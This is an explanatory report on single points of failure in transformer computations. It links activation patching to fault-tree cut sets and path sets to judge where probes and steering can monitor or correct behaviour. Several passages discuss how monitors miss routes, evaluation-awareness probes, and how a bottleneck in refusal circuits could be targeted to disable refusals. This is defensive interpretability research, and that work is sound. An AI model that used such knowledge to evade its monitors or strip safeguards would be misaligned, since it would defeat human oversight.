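# Single points of failure inside language model computations, and whether they are good places to monitor and intervene

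## How a transformer computes an answer and how patching tests its parts

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. The term comes from engineering but also applies to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model runs one forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token.

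A model may be unable to recall a fact or refuse a request without sending information through one particular place in that sequence. That place would then be a single point of failure for the behaviour. If such places exist, engineers could try putting a detector or a correction there. This would help only if the detector can pick up the behaviour at that place, or the correction can stop it without damaging the model's other behaviours.

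Reliability engineers use diagrams called fault trees to find weak points. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, instead use activation patching, which has produced most of the evidence about weak points in language models.

### The forward pass as a grid

A transformer's computation can be laid out as a grid, with one column for each token of the prompt and one row for each layer, the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each column starts with a vector that represents its token. Each layer then computes a vector and adds it to the one already there. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as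 a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between columns. At a given position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, mixes the vectors it finds there according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current column. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work inside one column. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiply back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a whole layer as two additions, which look like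 this once a rescaling step before each of them is left out:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(\text{this position and all earlier ones})$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

A final matrix turns the vector at the top of the last column into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

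Information in this grid can only move up and to the right. Anything the model works out at an early token has to reach the last column through an attention head before it can affect the next word. The top cell of the last column is a bottleneck for every prediction, because the model calculates the logits from that cell only. This bottleneck is not much use because all behaviours share it, so a useful one would have to be narrower or come earlier.

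Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which makes a single point of failure harder to find. A layer's output can reach a much later layer directly through that total or by way of any of the layers in between. Ferrando and colleagues show that a simplified model with two layers and one attention head in each has four separate paths from input to output. Each additional layer of that kind doubles the number of paths.

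Here, a site is any place in the forward pass that a researcher can read or change: the whole vector in one cell, the output of one head, one neuron, or a direction in the space of possible vectors. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls such units mediators, which differ in, among other things, how fine-grained they are and whether they are causal bottlenecks. In this report, a bottleneck is a site, or a very small set of sites, through which all the information a behaviour needs must pass. Elhage and colleagues use the word differently, for the crowding of the residual stream: halfway up a 50-layer model, there are about 100 times as many neurons below a cell as the cell has dimensions.

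### The recurring example

Much of the work on small models uses one grammatical task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", which is the indirect object and the name that occurs only once. They built the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and things, which makes it easy to change one word and leave the rest alone.

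The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The measure ignores all other words. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the same task is roughly 80%.

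The logit difference measures only the model's preference for one name over the other, so a component that raises both names equally, because some name ought to come next, doesn't change it. The measure also suits the way a transformer adds up its components' contributions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, while its contribution to the logit difference stays about the same. The paper also warns that if the model already strongly favours the wrong name, any damage that makes it less sure of everything will move the logit difference towards the right answer and make the damaged site look helpful.

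### Activation patching

An activation is the value a site has on a given input. Activation patching copies a site's activation from one run of the model into another. The method needs a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect. For the task above, the corrupted prompt can replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes Mary the giver and "John" the right answer.

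Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs it on the corrupted prompt again with one site overwritten by its saved clean value. All later calculations go ahead as normal from the altered value. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

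$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, the logit difference might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and rise to 0 when one head's clean output is restored. The score is then 3.5 divided by 7, or 0.5, which means that restoring that head alone reverses half of the drop.

Denoising patches a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether a site is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising patches a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the site. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the two tests can give different answers. Suppose component C produces the output only if both A and B give it the right input. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them,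 denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still provides the right input. In this second case, a researcher who only noised one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters.

Denoising a site high in the grid can restore everything because the site's clean value already contains the clean results of the components below it. A good denoising score therefore shows that the site contained the necessary information, not necessarily that it computed it. Identifying a bottleneck requires two results at the same site. If the clean value restores the behaviour, the site carries everything that was missing. If the corrupted value destroys the behaviour, no other route carries enough information to produce it without that site.

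Even then, the finding covers only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the two names in the first clause leaves the right answer unchanged, and patching between those prompts picks out sites that track the names' positions. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones removes the repetition that the task depends on, and patching then has an effect at many more sites. A site could be a single point of failure for which name the model predicts but play no part in making it predict a name rather than another kind of word.

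How the researcher corrupts the prompt can substantially change the result. Some studies add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while word replacement gave almost none. Across window sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with word replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, but they do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper results. An apparent bottleneck found with only one kind of corruption is weak evidence until it is also found with another.

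Ablation is related to patching but cruder. It removes a site's contribution without changing the prompt, and its versions differ in what they replace that contribution with.

| Intervention | Run it alters | Value it puts in | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted | The site's clean value | Is the site enough to restore the behaviour? |
| Noising, or resample ablation | Clean | The site's value on another input | Does the behaviour need what the site says about this input? |
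| Mean ablation | Clean | The site's average over many inputs | Does the behaviour need what varies from input to input? |
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zero | Does the behaviour need the site's output at all? |

Setting a site's output to zero can disrupt calculations unrelated to the behaviour, because later components may rely on the site's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing, so they replaced outputs with averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information they wanted to remove, that one name is repeated. The choice of ablation method affects any later claim about how few parts a behaviour needs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the share of the full model's performance that a set of components recovers changes with the method and can exceed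 100%.

The other difficulty is the amount of compute patching takes. Every patch needs its own forward pass, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron sites, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each site's activation by the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to a very small change there. It misses components that have almost no effect when changed slightly but a large effect when fully replaced, as happens when an attention weight is already close to its limit. It also misses components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

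*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked the gradient estimates for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task, and found average errors from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The paper traces most of the error to non-linear steps further up the network. On the Mary and John task, one GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a search for weak points that used only gradients could miss it. The errors tend to be concentrated in a few components, so a modest number of exact patches can correct much of the total error. In an example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of it.

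### What a detector and a correction need from a site

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations. It adds little computation because the model already calculates those activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. These probes take the vectors from one layer in the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt. The paper's findings informed probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

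A monitor needs a readable signal on every route by which the behaviour can come about. A full row of the grid covers every route, because everything above the row depends on what is in it, but the signal there may not be readable. Low in the grid, the model may not yet have computed what the detector is meant to detect. In a long prompt, the few tokens that matter may be hard to pick out among thousands of others. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they had to design new ways of combining the tokens.

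Relying on a single cell is riskier. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the vector at the last token to tell test prompts from real use. In five models, the probes worked best from the middle layers upwards. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance everywhere except the first few layers, so the study also tried averaging over all the tokens for that model. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy shows only that a property correlates with the activations at that site, and the model may not use it. A correlation may be enough for an alarm, as long as it holds on inputs unlike the training data.

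Steering can correct a model's behaviour using the same kind of direction that a linear probe finds. It adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A correction must stop the unwanted behaviour through every route, including ordinary parallel paths and the backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. It must also leave everything else the model does intact, which patching scores can't show because they measure only the behaviour under study.

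The second demand is hard to meet. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three open models at one middle layer each and scored the results on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average (33% to 50% of the pairs tested), while steering in random directions changed almost nothing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including plain prompting and retraining, on two models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and no steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target behaviour without doing more harm elsewhere. Both studies mostly steered at a fixed middle layer, and neither chose that layer by using patching to find a bottleneck for the behaviour. Steering at such a bottleneck might do less damage, or more if many other behaviours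 also depend on it, as they plainly do on the top of the last column.

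## Fault trees and cut sets, applied to a forward pass

Before steering at a bottleneck, a researcher has to distinguish it from a site that contributes to the behaviour but that the model could do without. Reliability engineers have used fault trees for this kind of question since the early 1960s. A fault tree is a diagram of how the failures of parts combine to make a whole system fail, and engineers use it to find the smallest combinations that are enough to cause that failure. The method comes from work on missiles and power plants, but most of its concepts have counterparts in interpretability under other names.

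### Origins

According to a Boeing report on aircraft design, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962. Ericson (1999), in slides on its history, dates it to about 1961 and credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, along with A. Mearns. They developed it for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Dave Haasl of Boeing recognised its value for safety work in 1963, and Boeing then applied it to the whole missile system.

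The nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA adopted it later. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recall that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of a successful moon mission. The result discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

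### The parts of a fault tree

A fault tree shows how one failure, called the top event, can happen. The analyst works backwards from it to basic events, which are causes that need no further explanation, such as the failure of a single part. Gates show how failures combine to cause the failure above them in the tree. An OR gate passes a failure on if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate only if all of them do. A voting gate passes it on if at least a set number of its inputs fail, such as two out of three.

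Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, use a fire protection system as their example. The system fails if it doesn't detect a fire or doesn't put it out. Detection fails only if both sensors fail ($x_1$ and $x_2$). The sprinklers fail if there is no water ($x_3$), if something blocks the nozzles ($x_4$), or if nothing sets them off. Nothing sets them off if the automatic trigger fails ($x_5$) and the remote control is also out of action, because its communication channel has broken ($x_6$) or a cyberattack has made the channel unavailable ($x_7$). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the condition for failure is:

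$$F = x_3 \lor x_4 \lor (x_1 \land x_2) \lor (x_5 \land x_6) \lor (x_5 \land x_7)$$

Engineers call this formula the structure function. It takes the state of every part (1 for failed, 0 for working) and returns 1 if the system fails.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does so. The fire system has five minimal cut sets: {x3}, {x4}, {x1, x2}, {x5, x6} and {x5, x7}. The water supply and the nozzles are single points of failure because the failure of either one is a minimal cut set on its own. However, the system is more likely to fail because both sensors fail. Barrère and Hankin give the two sensors failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.02, which is ten times the probability of blocked nozzles.

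The gates describe how the system fails, so they are the reverse of what it needs to work. The sensors sit under an AND gate because detection fails only if both fail; either one is enough to detect a fire. An AND gate therefore indicates redundancy, and an OR gate means the system needs every input. Barrère and Hankin turn the fault tree into a success tree by swapping the two kinds of gate and replacing each failure with its absence.

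### Four sites in a forward pass

Suppose a language model has to carry a fact from an early token to the last one. Site A, an MLP layer at the early token, writes the fact into the residual stream. Two attention heads, H1 and H2, each copy it to the last token. Site W, a later MLP layer at the last token, uses the fact to write the right answer and needs only one of the two copies. The top event is that the model doesn't give the right answer.

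Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small" when building the tree. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or a lack of water reaching it. The analyst should work back along the pipe from there rather than jump to a burst main in the street.

The same small steps work for the four sites. The answer fails if W fails or if W receives no usable copy of the fact. W receives no copy only if both heads deliver nothing. A head delivers nothing if it fails itself or if A has failed, because then there is nothing to copy. Put together, these steps give:

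$$F = W \lor \big((H_1 \lor A) \land (H_2 \lor A)\big)$$

Multiplying out the large bracket gives four combinations: {H1, H2}, {H1, A}, {A, H2} and {A}. Both of the pairs that contain A are redundant, because A is enough without the head. What remains is:

$$F = A \lor W \lor (H_1 \land H_2)$$

The minimal cut sets are {A}, {W} and {H1, H2}. Each of the four sites can be working or broken, which gives 16 combinations. The behaviour stops in 13 of them, and in each of those 13, all the sites in at least one minimal cut set are broken.

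Site A appears twice in the first formula, once behind each head. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives a similar example of a computer with two redundant processors that share a power supply. The power supply appears in both branches of the tree, but it is one part, so losing it stops both processors. Similarly, a model with many heads that copy the same fact may still depend on one site that they all read.

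### Path sets

A path set is the opposite of a cut set. If every part in a path set works, the system works, even if everything else fails. The four-site example has two minimal path sets, {A, H1, W} and {A, H2, W}. The closest equivalent in interpretability is a circuit, a subset of a model's components that reproduces a behaviour when the researcher ablates the rest.

The minimal cut sets are exactly the smallest sets that "hit" every path set, meaning that they include at least one member of each. To see why, take any set of parts and break them all. If the set misses some path set entirely, every member of that path set still works, so the system works too, and the broken parts are not a cut set. If the set hits every path set, then no path set is intact and the system fails. Ruijters and Stoelinga write this as a second formula for the top event, in which every minimal path set must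 lose a member. For the four sites it is:

$$F = (A \lor H_1 \lor W) \land (A \lor H_2 \lor W)$$

Each bracket stands for one path set. A and W appear in both brackets, so either of them makes the whole formula true. Otherwise, H1 must make the first bracket true and H2 the second. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A}, {W} and {H1, H2}, the same three as before.

Conversely, the minimal path sets are the smallest sets that contain at least one event from every cut set. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small tree for the presence of the COVID-19 virus at a workplace. The virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects the infection, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. These two pairs of events are the minimal cut sets, so the system has no single point of failure. Keeping the virus out requires preventing one event from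 each pair, and the four ways to choose those events are the minimal path sets.

The relationship is useful when a researcher has found one circuit but not all of them. A single point of failure belongs to every path set, so it must be in the circuit already found. If that circuit is {A, H1, W}, the researcher only needs to test those three sites, one by one. But the circuit alone doesn't show which of them are single points of failure. A researcher who didn't know about H2 might think H1 was as indispensable as A.

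### How much each site matters

The behaviour survives when A and W both work and at least one head works. If each of the four parts fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.802, so the behaviour fails with probability of about 0.198.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two routes gives a figure that is much too low, because both routes run through A and W and so do not fail independently. Each route needs three working parts, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, and the product for the two routes is 0.073. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn against this mistake with an extreme case, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event.

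Importance measures rank the parts. The statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed one in 1969, the rate at which the probability of system failure changes as one part's failure probability changes. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, show that this rate equals a simple difference:

$$I_B(i) = P(\text{system fails} \mid i \text{ has failed}) - P(\text{system fails} \mid i \text{ works})$$

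If A has failed, the behaviour is certain to fail. If A works, the behaviour fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.109. The Birnbaum importance of A is the difference, 0.891, and W has the same value by symmetry. For H1 the two probabilities are 0.271 and 0.19, so its importance is only 0.081.

Haugen and Rausand define a part's Fussell-Vesely importance as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has failed, given that the system has failed. For A this is 0.1 divided by 0.198, or 0.505. For either head it is 0.01 divided by 0.198, or 0.050, because both heads must fail for their cut set to fail. Ruijters and Stoelinga use a looser definition, the share of system failures in which the part has failed. That raises a head's value to 0.137, since it includes cases in which one head had failed but A or W caused the system failure.

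Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely importance both rank A and W far above the heads in the four-site example, but the two measures can disagree sharply. In the fire system, blocked nozzles have a Birnbaum importance of 0.97 and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.07, while the first sensor has 0.10 and 0.67. Blocked nozzles almost guarantee that the system fails, but they are rare, whereas both sensors fail together fairly often.

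Birnbaum's measure suits a language model better because it doesn't depend on how often the part itself fails. Haugen and Rausand say some may regard this as a weakness, but attention heads don't wear out. In these experiments, a site stops contributing because a researcher disables it, so the useful figure is the effect of disabling it.

### Patching the same four sites

We can apply patching to the same example, starting with noising. Noising A stops the behaviour because both heads then copy the wrong fact. Noising W also stops it. Noising either H1 or H2 alone has no effect, because the other head still delivers a good copy. Noising one site at a time therefore finds both single points of failure, A and W, but misses both heads.

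Denoising, by contrast, gives all four sites a perfect score. Restoring A gives both heads the right fact. Restoring either H1 or H2 gives W one good copy, which is enough. Restoring W puts the right answer in directly.

| Site | Minimal cut set | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Noising it alone | Denoising it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | 0.891 | 0.505 | Behaviour stops | Behaviour returns |
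| H1 | {H1, H2} | 0.081 | 0.050 | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| H2 | {H1, H2} | 0.081 | 0.050 | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| W | {W} | 0.891 | 0.505 | Behaviour stops | Behaviour returns |

A large restoration effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is a single point of failure. H1 restores the behaviour completely, but the model can do without it. Someone who used only the denoising column to choose a site to block would have an even chance of picking a head, and blocking that head would have no effect on the behaviour.

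Restoring one site is enough, even though every minimal path set has three members, because the heads and W are faulty in a corrupted run but have not failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish between these two conditions. A relay that doesn't close when it receives a voltage has failed. A relay that closes at the wrong time, because something upstream sent it a voltage by mistake, is in a faulty state but has not failed. Similarly, the heads and W work normally on the wrong input, so once H1 has the right value, W can use it. To test whether {A, H1, W} is a path set, the researcher would have to leave those three sites alone and ablate everything else.

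Finding the pair of heads requires noising two sites at once. The example has six pairs, five of which contain A or W and so add nothing new. Noising the sixth, {H1, H2}, stops the behaviour. In a real model this search soon takes a lot of compute. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. San Martín Silva and López Droguett (2024), in *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification*, describe the same growth in engineering, where the number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of parts. Engineers often look only for small cut sets, because many parts are unlikely to fail together.

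A researcher could use Birnbaum's measure to detect backups with less computation. Noising one site while the rest are intact gives its importance when the other sites never fail, which is 1 for A and 0 for a head. If the researcher also knocks out each of the other sites at random, the measured importance of the heads rises above 0. At a knockout rate of one in ten, H1 has an average effect of 0.081. At one in two, its effect is 0.125, compared with 0.375 for A. These last two figures are also the share of all combinations of working and failed states of the other sites in which the site decides the outcome, a version of Birnbaum's measure that needs no failure probabilities. Random knockouts would show that H1 matters under some conditions, but finding its partner would take further tests.

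### Choosing where to put detectors and corrections

An engineer who finds a small cut set in an aircraft has found a weakness and will probably add a spare. Someone trying to stop a model from lying wants small cut sets, because the top event is now the end of the unwanted behaviour. A cut set is then a place to block the lying, and redundancy makes it harder to block. For a behaviour that people want to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, a single point of failure is again a weakness, because anyone who wants to disable the refusals can target it.

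An aircraft engineer wants to know about as many cut sets as possible, because any of them might fail. Someone trying to block a model's behaviour needs only one, provided that intervening there doesn't ruin the model's other abilities. In the example, they could apply a correction at A, at W, or at heads H1 and H2 together. Correcting H1 alone would leave the route through H2 open.

Detectors likewise cover every route only if their sites form a cut set. Otherwise, by the argument about path sets, some path set contains none of those sites, and the behaviour can occur without any of them. If the fact travelled through H2 alone, a detector on H1 would have nothing to read, except perhaps a correlated trace that the model doesn't use.

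The monitored sites must form a cut set, and the detector must also be able to read the signal at each one. Suppose that each detector catches the behaviour 90% of the time when it passes through its site. Every route passes through both A and W, so if the errors of the detectors there are independent, only 1% of cases escape both. When the behaviour uses just one of the heads H1 and H2, only the detector at that head can catch it, and 10% of those cases escape. The 1% figure is optimistic, because two detectors trained on the same examples could easily miss the same cases.

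### Where the analogy strains

Engineers usually know how a machine's parts connect before they draw its fault tree. A transformer's wiring is also known, but it allows nearly every component to influence every later one, and only experiments show which connections a behaviour uses. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, note that even in engineering, experts traditionally build fault trees by hand and check them by judgement. They also note that parts don't always fail independently, and that AND and OR gates can't always express how a system behaves.

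Gates are a particularly poor fit for activations, which take graded values. The researcher has to decide how far the behaviour must weaken before it counts as stopped, and this choice can change the cut sets. If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference, both are single points of failure when the behaviour needs a difference above 3, but neither is when it needs a difference above 1. Some components also suppress the behaviour, so removing them strengthens it. Engineers call a system noncoherent if the failure of a part can prevent the failure of the whole. San Martín Silva and López Droguett give the example of a broken pump that stops fuel from reaching a failing engine and so prevents an explosion. The argument that cut sets are the sets that hit every path set assumes that further failures never help, and this assumption is false for noncoherent systems.

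In a model, unlike in a machine, the experimenter causes the failure and chooses its form. A valve can stick open or stick closed, with different effects, and Ruijters and Stoelinga describe extensions of fault trees that allow for several such states. Similarly, an experimenter can ablate a head by fixing its output at zero, at its average or at its value on another prompt. A site could be a single point of failure under one of these ablations but not the others. The ablation may also change what other parts of the model do, as when a backup head takes over. Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss machines that switch to a standby unit after the first failure, and advise analysts to examine the second failure with the standby already in place.

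The number of members in a cut set depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If H1 and H2 are in the same layer and the researcher treats all of that layer's heads as one site, the pair {H1, H2} becomes a single point of failure. At the coarsest level, a full row of the grid is a single point of failure for everything the model does. So saying that a behaviour has a single point of failure is informative only if the site is small compared with the model. Engineers also routinely choose a level of detail, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call the resolution of the analysis.

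The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system in a given configuration, with assumed inputs. An aircraft has a limited range of operating conditions, but people can type anything into a language model. Suppose that on another kind of prompt the fact comes from a different site, B, and reaches W through H2, which adds the path set {B, H2, W}. The minimal cut sets across both kinds of prompt are {W}, {A, B}, {A, H2} and {H1, H2}. W is still a single point of failure but A no longer is, though an experiment that used only the first kind of prompt would have identified both as single points of failure.

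## What theory says about finding cut sets in neural networks

Some cut sets are the same for every prompt because they follow from the transformer's architecture. Finding narrower, more useful ones requires a search, and several groups of theorists have worked out what such a search can find and how much computation it needs. Most of them define cut sets and path sets under other names, though none draws a fault tree.

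### Cut sets that come with the architecture

The widest of these is a full row of the grid. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that information cannot bypass a row in the usual modern design, and they confirm this by patching whole rows. They gave a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced every residual vector at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". Whichever of the 30 layers they patched, the model answered "Canberra", and its next-token probabilities were identical to those for the Australian question. The result was the same at all 24 layers of a second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

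The row has to include every column. When a model writes a long answer, it usually stores some results from earlier tokens at every layer so that attention heads can reuse them. A researcher who changes only the newest column at a middle layer leaves the stored results of the earlier columns intact, and heads in higher layers can still read them. Qasim and colleagues, who mainly studied this store, could recompute it exactly from the residual vectors in five of the six models they tested. In the sixth, Gemma 3 4B, many layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and there the recomputation also requires each token's position in the window.

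At the top of the grid, the cut set shrinks to one cell, the last position at the last layer. The bottom row is the prompt in vector form, so replacing it amounts to typing in a different prompt. If two prompts differ in a single token, the bottom cell of that token's column is a cut set of one for the difference between them. In the Mary and John sentences, changing who gives the drink changes one token, so the difference enters the grid through that token's bottom cell and leaves through the last position at the last layer, whatever happens in between.

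A useful bottleneck would lie between those two cells, after the model has computed something a detector could look for but before that result has merged with everything else that affects the choice of word. It would also be much narrower than a row, and few other behaviours would depend on it. The architecture doesn't guarantee that such a site exists.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a single point of failure exists depends on how the model's components combine their inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways. A component behind an AND gate is active only if it receives all its inputs, while a component behind an OR gate needs just one. The activity of a component behind an ADDER gate is the sum of its inputs. These gates describe what a component needs in order to work, whereas gates in a fault tree describe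 what makes it fail, so an OR gate indicates redundancy here and an AND gate does in a fault tree.

Chen and colleagues built each gate in a toy transformer with one layer and two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second head outputs 1.5. A final component receives the sum of the two outputs, $x$. It computes $\max(0, x-1)$ for the AND gate and $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ for the OR gate, and passes $x$ on unchanged for the ADDER gate. Removing a head sets its output to zero.

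| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Noising one head at a time finds | Denoising one head at a time finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both heads | Neither head |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither head | Both heads |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both heads | Both heads |

The first two rows match the toy case that Heimersheim and Nanda used to compare noising with denoising. Either method detects an ADDER gate, because each input affects the output regardless of the other input's value.

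Researchers usually search real models with automated programs, most of which use noising. ACDC tests the connections between components one at a time and permanently removes each one that makes little difference. At an OR gate, it removes whichever connection it tests first, because the other compensates, and then has to keep the other. EdgePruning, which trains a set of on-off switches for all the connections at once, also tends to keep just one, and which one it keeps depends on the starting values. EAP, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while the others stay intact, finds neither. So a circuit from one of these programs may be a good path set without showing that the model has a backup for one of its members.

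This makes the results of a search somewhat arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran each program on GPT-2 small 30 times with different random seeds, both with noising alone and with noising and denoising combined. On the Mary and John task, two ACDC circuits of 5,000 connections differed on about 127 more connections, on average, with noising alone than with the combination. For EdgePruning, the figure was about 510. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for small sets of components that are enough for a single prediction. Sets found from two different starting points shared, on average, about a third of their combined members.

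Chen and colleagues can also combine the two interventions to sort the connections by gate. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. To check the labels on the Mary and John task, they removed either one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measured how much GPT-2 small's next-token probabilities changed. At AND gates, removing two connections changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. At OR gates, removing one changed them little. At ADDER gates, removing two changed them clearly more than removing one.

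These results partly follow from how the connections are labeled. A connection is labeled OR if removing it alone does little, and AND if restoring it alone does little. For an AND gate with two inputs, finding that restoring one input does little is nearly the same as finding that removing the second input after the first has no further effect. The agreement is still somewhat informative, because the removals start from a working model, while denoising starts from a fully corrupted run.

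The labels also fit well with the jobs that Wang and colleagues had already identified for many heads on this task, which gives more independent support. AND gates mostly combine inputs from heads with different jobs. For example, a head that continues repeated patterns needs input both from a head that detects a repeated name and from one that attends to the previous token. OR gates take input almost entirely from heads with the same job, as one would expect of backups.

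The labels can't show how much of a language model is redundant, because the proportions depend on which program finds the circuits. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EdgePruning found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its scoring each connection separately, so that the joint effect of an AND gate is divided among its members. EAP found few OR connections. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections appear only in the larger circuit and are mislabeled AND. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections, which reduced the errors but is still an assumption. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the wider point that the circuit a search finds depends on how researchers divide up the model, where they intervene and how they measure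 the match.

### How the threshold changes the answer

ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output in these experiments, and they have no counterpart among the basic gates of a fault tree. What makes an ADDER gate fail depends on the threshold the researcher sets.

In another toy circuit from Chen and colleagues, the minimal cut sets depend on how much output the behaviour requires. Component B1 needs both A1 and A2, component B2 needs either A3 or A4, and component C adds B1 and B2. Suppose B1 and B2 each contribute 1 when active. If the behaviour requires the full 2, the minimal cut sets are {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}. If any contribution above zero is enough, they are {A1, A3, A4} and {A2, A3, A4}. A1 is therefore a single point of failure only in the first case, even though the model is the same in both.

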